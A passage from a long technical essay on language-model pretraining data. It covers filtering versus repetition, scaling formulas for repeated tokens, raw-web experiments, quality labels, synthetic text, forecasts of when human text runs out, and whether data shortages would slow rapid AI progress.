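The first two make up 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically, and both depend on the scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an improvement that saves only a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as 7.9-fold at an easy target loss and 29-fold at a harder one.

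Better data could explain the remaining factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000, but so could better tokenizers or a long list of small improvements. The forum post that shared Millidge's essay misread the paper on this question, and the poster later added a correction. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, replied to such readings that "we don't claim that data must make up the remaining gap".

The remainder is also too uncertain to credit to anything. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, so the projection to 2023 is a very long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The lowest total would leave a factor of 45 unexplained, and the highest would leave nothing to explain.

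More importantly, the study wasn't designed to detect the effect of data. Every model trained on the same web corpus, C4, and the researchers measured loss on that corpus. They took a figure for the gain from better datasets, a factor of at most 3, from other people's work but left it out of the total because they considered it too uncertain. They now cite the September 2026 experiment as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect.

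The two experiments conflict less than their headlines do. The September experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list. It also used small budgets, where improvements that depend on scale help least. The two experiments roughly agree where they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that four popular refinements of the transformer together saved only about a quarter of the compute. They also found that combining improvements gave a gain of 7.9 times, much less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

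Epoch AI takes both explanations seriously but is not sure that either is right. Its best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs do not look different enough to account for that. Better data could explain some of the gap, and it would also explain why models improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

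*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the gains similarly in a worked example. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on DCLM's tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The post splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data. The data factor is within the range from the September experiment, but it is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models, and it was chosen to make the total come out right.

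For small models, the best available estimate is that better data has cut the computing power needed by a factor of 4 to 12 over six years. The researchers who measured this gain suspect that it shrinks with model size. A large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text, and a developer who filters strictly must train repeatedly on what is left. Li and colleagues found that ten ways of preparing data ranked almost the same for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.98). But the gaps between the methods could still narrow as models grow, and those models trained on only a small fraction of the available text.

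## When more data beats cleaner data

A strict filter does little harm as long as the text it keeps lasts through the whole training run. It did in most of the experiments where filtering gave better results, because each model trained on only a small part of the filtered text. A developer with a bigger training budget runs out of filtered text, and then has to either repeat it or add back some of the text that the filter removed.

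DCLM's final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, of which Su and colleagues estimated that only about 1 trillion are distinct. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or just over five passes through the dataset. If the estimate is right, the model would train on each distinct passage about 20 times on average. Whether strict filtering is still worthwhile at that scale depends on how quickly text becomes less useful with repetition.

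### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this loss of value by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. The first pass over U distinct tokens is then worth U, the next (1 − δ)U, the next (1 − δ)²U, and so on. The sum is approximately

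D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here D′ is the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much. R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs, and R* is (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* as about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. (The paper's main text gives the loss per repeat as 1 − 1/R*, or 94 percent, but the derivation in its appendix shows that this is a slip.)

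| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of fresh text | Average value per token, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 16% |

However long the training lasts, the effective data never exceeds about 16.4 times the distinct text.

The common rule that text can be repeated about four times comes from the same experiments. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Test scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, although people sometimes treat four as the point where repetition stops helping.

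The formula probably overstates the value of heavy repetition. Under the formula, extra epochs can stop helping but can never do harm, and the researchers left out runs that clearly broke this assumption. In some models trained for 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training.

### A small clean set or a large mixed one

Suppose a filter reduces a developer's pool of 1 trillion tokens to 100 billion clean ones, and the average token in the full pool is worth half as much as a clean one. The formula then gives the following amounts of effective data, in billions of clean tokens.

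| Training budget | Passes over the clean set | Effective data, clean set | Passes over the full pool | Effective data, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 781 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 trillion | 20 | 1,191 | 2 | 984 |
| 3 trillion | 30 | 1,405 | 3 | 1,438 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 1,636 | 10 | 3,907 |

The clean set is clearly better for a budget of 1 trillion tokens. The two options are equal just below 3 trillion, and at 10 trillion the full pool is worth more than twice as much as the clean set. If the average token in the pool were worth only a fifth of a clean one, they would not be equal until about 10.7 trillion.

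On these assumptions, the full pool always overtakes the clean set eventually, provided the discarded text has any value. Repeating either dataset yields at most 16.4 times the value of one pass, and one pass over the full pool includes everything in the clean set plus whatever the discarded text adds. This matters in practice only if someone has enough compute to reach the point where the full pool overtakes the clean set.

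The calculation simplifies real training by treating poor text as a smaller amount of good text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that no single count of effective tokens can describe a mixture. In their formula, each part of the data reduces error at its own rate, which halves after a certain number of repeats.

One experiment compared filtered and unfiltered data for training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. It started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the 10 percent whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the models with filtered data led by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million samples the models with unfiltered data were ahead. By then, training had used each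 filtered pair about 35 times.

Goyal and colleagues also varied the strictness of a similar filter. In the shortest runs, of 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best and keeping 40 percent worked worst. In runs of 640 million samples, the order was reversed. They conclude that choosing a good filter requires knowing how much compute the training will use.

The 35-repeat figure does not apply to language models. A CLIP model learns by comparing each pair with the others, so *n* pairs offer roughly *n*² comparisons. The researchers also warn that a larger pool might delay the crossing considerably. Still, the reversal is direct evidence that a filter that helps in a short training run can hurt in a long one.

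### Ten passes over the best tenth

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with text, with a result more favourable to filtering. The larger dataset was RefinedWeb, web text that had passed only DCLM's rule-based cleaning. The smaller was DCLM's finished dataset, the tenth of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier scored highest. Training for ten epochs on the smaller dataset gave better test scores than one epoch on the larger, and the advantage held as compute increased by several orders of magnitude.

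This worked only after they doubled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise individual pages. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. With the usual weight decay, ten epochs of filtered text gave an average score of 48.9 on 22 tests. Doubling it raised the score to 52.3, compared with 55.0 for a single epoch of fresh filtered text. A developer who repeats data without adjusting the training settings will therefore overestimate how much repetition hurts performance.

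The result agrees with the repetition formula. Ten epochs are worth 7.8 epochs of fresh text, so the filtered set should win unless the average token in the larger set is worth at least 78 percent as much as a filtered one. But Fang and colleagues trained on the larger set only once here. They expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over its best tenth when data is much scarcer than compute.

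### Training on the raw web

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested that situation and also compared filtered text with unfiltered text. The title of their paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. They say filters may be another hand-designed method that works well on a small scale but eventually loses to simpler methods that make better use of compute.

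Most comparisons of datasets fix the amount of training. In this one, the researchers wanted to find the lowest loss that each dataset could produce with any amount of compute, so they increased the model size and the number of epochs until the gains levelled off or they ran out of compute. They could not do this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and they tuned the weight decay for each.

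The experiment on the smallest sample compared the raw text with five filtered versions. Three versions each used a single DCLM filter (English, repetition or stop-word). The fourth used all the rule-based cleaning, which reproduces RefinedWeb, and the fifth used the complete DCLM pipeline.

A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on raw text than on any of the four more loosely filtered versions, and the loss curves did not suggest that raw text would ever catch up. In models with 330 million parameters or more, raw text beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on raw text.

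This is more convincing because loss was measured on three cleaner collections, including *FineWeb-Edu*, rather than on raw web pages, which would have favoured the unfiltered set. Scores on three sets of easy questions were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

The complete DCLM pipeline leaves only about 14 million tokens of such a small sample, far too little to train a large model, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM's text. The raw sample and the more loosely filtered versions still beat DCLM's text when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

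### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then tested how bad data has to be before it does lasting harm. In one test they added gibberish documents built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. In another they added real web pages from outside the sample, with each page's words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

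Both kinds of junk hurt the model with 15 million parameters. The damage shrank as the models grew. Among models with 330 million parameters, those trained with the shuffled pages did better after about 11 billion training tokens than those trained on the ordinary sample alone. The eight-to-one mixture was the exception, though its loss was still falling when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

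Pages of shuffled words can help because they still show which words occur together. If the words of "The capital of France is Paris" appear in random order, a model can still learn that France and Paris are connected. Gibberish lacks this information and mostly didn't help, although a small amount lowered the loss slightly, perhaps by making memorisation harder.

The models trained with shuffled text did have one weakness. They lost their advantage at the first word of a document, where there is no context yet to show whether the page is in normal order. A few words later, they had enough context to distinguish shuffled text from normal text.

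To explain why size matters, the researchers analyse a much simpler model that multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank of the matrix, *r*, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data comes from several sources, each with its own pattern, and the input always reveals which source it came from. Each pattern has a strength σ, which is greater for sources that appear more often. With the patterns in order from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

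error = noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + …

where the numbers in brackets give each pattern's place in the order. The extra error comes only from patterns that do not fit.

Suppose the good text has a pattern of strength 2 and the junk has one of strength 3. A rank-one matrix can represent only one pattern, and it represents the junk's because that one is stronger. This leaves an extra error of 2² = 4 on the good text, which filtering out the junk would have prevented. A rank-two matrix represents both patterns, so the junk causes no extra error on the good text.

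This analysis fits the finding that junk data stopped hurting the larger models, but it does not explain why shuffled pages improved them. It also assumes a single matrix and unlimited data, unlike a real language model. The paper presents it as an explanation after the fact.

### When would the whole web win?

Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb on increasingly large samples to estimate when raw text would perform better at full scale. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on a sample of 670 million tokens, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. The required training therefore rose from under a billion tokens to about 100 billion, while the sample grew only 15-fold. Bigger models needed fewer epochs, and with an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but not on the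 largest.

They then extended these trends to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in DCLM's pool. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from DeepSeek V4, and the other assumed four epochs. In both, the crossing falls near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10^26 for today's largest pretraining runs and ten times the 2030 level in one forecast they cite.

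The two projections involve the same amount of compute but very different training runs. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the first implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters trained on the whole pool about 40 times, and the second implies a model with more than 170 trillion parameters trained on it four times. Forty passes over raw web text is much more repetition than most developers would consider, and a model of the second size may never exist.

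When the crossing will happen is therefore much less certain than whether it will. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach the crossing on the largest sample, and the forecast is more than a billion times that. Mlodozeniec and Frei extended similar curves by a factor of only 300 and got estimates that differed at least 14-fold. The loss also began to rise again in some runs of more than 100 epochs, so the raw text may never overtake the filtered text if the crossing requires that much repetition.

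The forecast also covers only RefinedWeb, which keeps far more text than the complete DCLM pipeline. It does not show how much compute a developer needs before a loose filter beats a strict one, and that point could come much earlier.

The experiments left out several features of real training. All the models were dense, so every parameter helps process every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the researchers suspect that these could be more sensitive to bad data. The experiments stopped after pretraining, so the effect of junk on a finished assistant is unknown. The text dates from before 2023 and contains little AI-generated writing. Small random samples also contain far fewer duplicates than the full web.

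### False statements still do harm

The most important exception to these results is text that reads well but is false. A model can learn to treat gibberish separately because gibberish looks different from normal prose, but a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page about France. A model of any size will learn the error if it trains on enough such pages.

Mohri and colleagues show that a filter helps with such errors only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the correct ones. If a model's answer reflects the share of relevant pages that support it, and 12 pages correctly name Paris for every one that wrongly names Copenhagen, the model gives Paris a probability of about 92 percent. A filter that keeps a fifth of the correct pages and a tenth of the wrong ones raises that probability to 96 percent, while swapping those shares lowers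 it to about 86 percent.

Many quality filters may not meet this condition. The filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it would leave the proportions of the two roughly unchanged. A very strict filter may also delete every correct page on an obscure subject. Removing falsehoods is therefore the strongest reason to keep filtering at very high compute, but ordinary filters do it badly.

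### Labelling poor text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep lower-quality text and label it as such. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate each document from 1 to 5 for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a short label, from "low" to "high", in front of the document before training. Prompts to the finished model begin with a label too, which steers the model toward text of that kind.

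One experiment compared labelling with deletion on a collection of mathematical text. A partly trained model with 7.5 billion parameters continued training on only the top-rated documents, on the top two grades, or on the top three, for up to eight epochs. Adding the lower grades improved scores on two mathematics tests, and the advantage grew with compute. With only the top grade, scores began to fall after about 10^21 FLOPs, apparently because the model was overfitting, or learning the particular documents too closely.

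The experiment is stronger evidence for keeping more data than for adding labels. Every version had labels, including the one with only top-rated text, so the difference between them came from the additional documents. The experiment doesn't show that labels make raw web pages safe to use, because the collection was carefully curated and the test included nothing below the middle grade.

Other experiments in the paper do isolate the effect of labels. On a broad mixture of web, mathematical and programming text, labelling the documents in two of its collections raised the average score on eight tests from 46.8 to 53.1. The gain depended on asking for the right label. "Medium-high" worked better than "high", and "medium-low" worked best for one set of programming tasks. This suggests that the ratings measure something useful but do not rank documents by how much a model learns from them.

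Labels may help because they supply information that a model would otherwise have to infer. In Mohri and colleagues' tests, models did worst on the parts of shuffled text where they could not yet identify the type of document, and small models had trouble throughout. A label provides that information before the text begins. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly by comparing labelled and unlabelled raw web text across model sizes.

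Labelling takes compute, since a model has to read and rate each document. Cui and colleagues include this in their compute figures and still find that labelled training needed up to 2.8 times less compute to reach the same scores. But labels did not always prevent further training from making a model worse. When Cui and colleagues continued training a stronger model on the mathematics collection, which had improved a weaker one, its score on grade-school problems fell from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them.

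### Repeating German, mathematics and medicine

For languages other than English, developers run short of good text in much smaller training runs. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) filtered 496 million German web pages for coherence, information and educational value. About 5 percent passed all three filters, leaving a core of 28 billion tokens. The paper then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, either repeating this core 3.6 times or using a random selection of pages once. Models trained on the core averaged 39.2 on six tests, against 34.4 for those trained on the random pages.

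The lead grew slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.1, when the model had 1 billion parameters. It also persisted when the smaller model trained for twice as long, on 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the core. Using the core throughout worked better than starting with random pages and finishing with the core.

Aynetdinov and colleagues present this as evidence that repetition helps well beyond four epochs. It does, but the repetition formula already predicts this. Seven passes over 28 billion tokens are worth about 170 billion fresh ones, so repetition reduced the data's value by only about 15 percent. The random pages were never repeated, and the largest model had 1 billion parameters. The experiment covers the range in which strict filtering should perform better.

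In one of its comparisons, a model trained for nearly five passes over another team's strictly filtered German set of 21 billion tokens scored 33.1, lower than the model trained on random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models used to select the text. Repeating a small set is therefore worthwhile only if the filter has actually selected better text.

How often to repeat data also depends on its subject. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed a fixed amount of specialised text into ordinary web text and repeated it one to seven times. They kept the total amount of training the same, so each additional pass replaced fresh web pages. They then measured the loss on unseen text from the same subject.

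| Subject | Number of passes with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medicine | 3 to 4 |

More predictable text could be repeated more times before further passes stopped helping, with a correlation of −0.94 between the best number of passes and the lowest loss reached. According to the researchers, a model can learn both general patterns and accidental details from repeated text. Predictable text has fewer accidental details, so memorising them becomes a problem only after more passes.

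In a direct comparison of repeated text with fresh text from the same subject, four passes over a set of mathematical text worked nearly as well as one pass over a set four times as large. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply after two passes, so the four-epoch rule is only an average across kinds of text that differ widely.

Earlier studies had found that larger models tolerate less repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues confirmed this when they trained every model on the same number of tokens. But when they gave larger models proportionally more tokens, as developers usually do, the best number of passes over the data rose slightly with model size.

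The best number of passes over a small stock of excellent text rises far too slowly to keep up with growing training budgets. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of mathematics and repeats them five times. They make up 5 percent of a training run of 1 trillion tokens but only 0.5 percent of a run of 10 trillion. To keep the share at 5 percent, the developer would have to repeat them 50 times, but the best number of passes rises by much less than tenfold. The rest of the larger run has to come from new mathematical text or other material.

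### How strictly to filter

These results support a rule that depends on how much training a developer can run and how much good text is available. The developer should keep repeating the good text until the model would learn less from another pass over it than from a first pass over the best text the filter excluded. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that a fifth pass is worth about 77 percent as much as the first, a tenth about 56 percent and a twentieth about 29 percent. The decline is probably steeper for Wikipedia or medical text.

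The rule does not require a single cut-off. Fang and colleagues also tried repeating individual documents according to their quality. They drew 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 280 billion that contained many duplicates. Using only the best documents, about three times each, gave an average score of 40.4 on 22 tests, while using the best up to five times and weaker ones less often gave 41.2. The difference is small, but varying the number of repeats lets a developer use more of the pool while still favoring the better documents.

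A developer of small models rarely has to loosen the filter, because even a strict one leaves plenty of English text, but today's largest training runs need more than a strict filter leaves. With 5 × 10^26 FLOPs and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on some 41 trillion tokens. That would take almost 11 passes over DCLM's finished set, and the last pass would be worth only about half as much as fresh text of the same quality. RefinedWeb's looser rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens, if they keep the same 13 percent of the full pool as they did of Mohri and colleagues' sample, and the developer would need little more than one pass. A developer at this scale should already be adding the higher-quality text that DCLM's classifier rejects, but has far too little compute for the raw web to be the best choice.

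## Whether the supply of data is running out

Loosening a filter helps only while there is rejected text left to add. The largest training sets have grown much faster than the web. If this trend continues, developers will eventually have used all the human writing worth training on, however well they select it. This is the strongest argument that quantity is the bottleneck.

The best-known forecast of when the supply of data will run out is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the stock of public human text and compares it with the growth of training sets.

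### From web pages to a date

The forecast has five steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team put a range on each number and simulated the result, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
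2. Between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on.
3. Repetition makes this text worth up to five times its size. Muennighoff and colleagues' results allow a factor of up to about 15, but reaching it would take far more passes than developers normally make. With a fifth of the text usable and a threefold gain from repetition, 510 trillion raw tokens become about 300 trillion effective ones, which is the published estimate.
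4. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and sets had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010. A second projection starts from forecasts of compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The team gave the two equal weight.
5. The size of the largest training set reaches the effective stock in 2028, by the median estimate, with an 80 percent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

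The date comes sooner if developers train small models on extra text. The stock lasts until 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and would have run out in 2025 with a hundred times the usual number.

### A forecast of quantity with quality in it

The second step is a judgement about quality, and revising that judgement has already changed the estimate once. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that such text was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, and this alone made the estimate five times as large. Allowing for repetition multiplied it by a further two to five.

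The press kept citing the older date for a while. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that a Stanford publication had made headlines with a forecast that the largest models could run out of new text that year. The study's leader told her that companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that data quality has no accepted measure, and they too judge a dataset by how well a model does after training on it. Their range of 10 to 40 percent rests on a few filtering experiments, and other developers have chosen different cutoffs. The table below repeats the calculation for different shares, with the same threefold gain from repetition and an assumed largest training set of 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024, growing 2.4-fold a year.

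| Share of web text counted as usable | Usable tokens | Effective tokens | Year the largest training set reaches this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (DCLM's finished set) | 8 trillion | 24 trillion | 2025 |
| 10% | 51 trillion | 153 trillion | 2027 |
| 20% | 102 trillion | 306 trillion | 2028 |
| 40% | 204 trillion | 612 trillion | 2029 |
| 100% | 510 trillion | 1,530 trillion | 2030 |

The supply of data ran out last year by DCLM's standard, although its English-only filter is too strict for a multilingual model. If every page counts, the supply lasts until 2030.

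The years vary less than the amounts of text because exponential growth uses up even a large stock quickly. The last row has more than 60 times as much text as the first but lasts less than five years longer. For the same reason, doubling the value of the stock postpones the date by only about ten months.

The shortage takes effect gradually, because a developer who has used the best fifth of the web can move on to the next fifth, which improves a model less per token. Developers can also train larger models on the same data. Epoch AI estimates that this could give gains equal to about a hundredfold increase in compute before they level off.

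### The training sets of 2025 and 2026

The forecast period has begun, and the training sets that developers have disclosed since 2024 allow a partial check of the forecast. The figures below come from *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of open models and their training data; the model descriptions *MiMo-V2.5* (Xiaomi) and *LongCat-2.0* (Meituan); and The Decoder's article *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

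| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | April 2026 | about 48 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | more than 35 trillion |

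The forecast's trend reaches about 58 trillion tokens in mid-2026. The record of 48 trillion is a little below that and equals about a sixth of the effective stock. But nearly all of the growth came before May 2025. Over the following year the record rose by only a fifth, and Xiaomi's total includes images, audio and later stages of training. A shortage of good text could explain the slowdown, but so could a shift of computing power to reinforcement learning. The table leaves out the strongest American models because their developers do not publish these figures.

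Growth in compute points to a slightly later date than 2028. The forecast puts exhaustion at 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, a hundred times Mohri and colleagues' figure for today's largest pretraining runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 percent. At the fourfold rate, compute would reach that level in a little over three years, in late 2029.

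Token totals have also become a poorer guide to how much human writing a model has used. Meta reported using no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1. Arcee trained a later model, Trinity Large, on 17 trillion tokens and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists about 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. Web pages and question-answering text make up a quarter of this, and most of the rest is worked solutions, rewritten documents and other material meant to teach reasoning.

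Even the unit of measurement varies, because tokenizers divide text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, using a tokenizer that can store several words as one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers the paper compares.

### Learning more from the same text

If compute keeps growing and text does not, developers can use the extra compute to learn more from each page. Kim and colleagues tested how far this can go by training on only 200 million tokens of DCLM's web text, with no limit on compute.

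The experiments started with the usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model. With ordinary settings, both eventually made the model worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with these settings was 3.75. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation, prevented the decline, though the larger models needed about 30 times the standard amount. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

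An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models trained separately on the same data, did better still. Each model starts from different random values and tends to learn different patterns, so together they capture more of what the text contains. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a projected loss of 3.17, which the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

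Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every request. The team therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original data. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

A separate test with mathematical text produced a larger gain. A combination of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens repeated several times, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the standard settings averaged 39.2 percent. Some of this gain came from better settings, which the researchers did not apply to the larger dataset. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

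The method is much further from practical use in ordinary pretraining. The 1.4-billion-parameter models were 140 times larger than Chinchilla's ratio would give for 200 million tokens. At the same seven parameters per token, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have 280 trillion parameters. Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage in tests on up to 1.6 billion tokens, but today's training sets are more than 20,000 times larger. Even if the fivefold gain holds at that scale, it would postpone exhaustion by less than two years if training sets keep growing at their past rate.

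### Rewriting what people have written

Paying people to write more general pretraining text is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating text at about half that rate.

The most common way to use such output is to have a language model restate a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article, and add the result to the training set. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested how much of this text is useful by training more than 1,000 models. With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web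 text. Textbook-style text alone gave notably higher losses in many subjects, which suggests that phi-1's success with generated textbooks depended partly on its narrow task.

The study also tested for model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose the rarer features of human writing. It found no sign of this with rewritten pages but some signs in mixtures that contained generated textbooks. It covered only one round of generation, whereas developers would go through many rounds if the web filled up with machine-written pages. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's developers already filter mass-produced, automatically generated text out of their web data.

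More synthetic text eventually stops helping. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), researchers turned mathematical web pages into new training material. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), a model with 123 billion parameters generated the material, and the gains for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters levelled off near 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the size of the largest training sets, but the result covers only mathematics, and a wider range of source pages might raise the limit.

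Some of the gain in experiments like this comes from using a large model to write the training text, because it passes on knowledge that a small model lacks. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use this way. Stronger evidence that rewriting itself helps comes from experiments where the model generating the text has no such advantage. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model outperformed the first. Rewriting can therefore bring out more of what a corpus contains, but it can't supply a fact that neither the corpus nor the model doing the rewriting has.

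The way developers generate synthetic text also affects how well models perform, so they still have to work out which text is worth generating, however much they can afford to make. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares its synthetic data with the best rival dataset its researchers tested, which came from Nvidia's Nemotron project. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points higher, respectively, when trained on the BeyondWeb data.

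### Practice that a computer can mark

Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing games very quickly. The rules of chess determine who won, so every game yields a reliable result with almost no extra work.

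Most work has no such rules, and the scarce input becomes tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming tasks and the model makes 100 attempts at each, with 5,000 tokens per attempt. This produces 5 billion tokens, but only some of the tasks teach the model anything. If each attempt at a task has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that any of the 100 attempts will succeed is less than 10 percent. If the model solves the task every time, there is nothing left to reinforce. The useful tasks are those the model solves some of the time, and it solves them more reliably as it improves, so the developer keeps needing harder ones.

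Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* describes high-quality, difficult problems for AI agents as scarce. To make more, the company built a system of cooperating models that sets a task's difficulty by the amount of information involved, the complexity of the tools and how much the agent has to interact with a user. Such a system reduces the need for tasks written by experts. But reinforcement learning also has a data quality problem, because the model learns from the faults if the generated tasks are unsolvable or the checker accepts wrong answers.

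### Would a data shortage stop rapid progress?

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case for the claim in its title. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of a skill its data doesn't cover (coverage).

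The first phase lasts until AI systems match human researchers at developing AI. Forethought finds it plausible that data limits will delay this phase. It grants that limited data quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thinks the limited supply of good internet text held progress back in 2025, and that reinforcement learning compensated. Coverage may be a harder problem, since computer code is plentiful but very little data shows how a good researcher decides what to try next.

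The second phase is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to matter here. Better software gets the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

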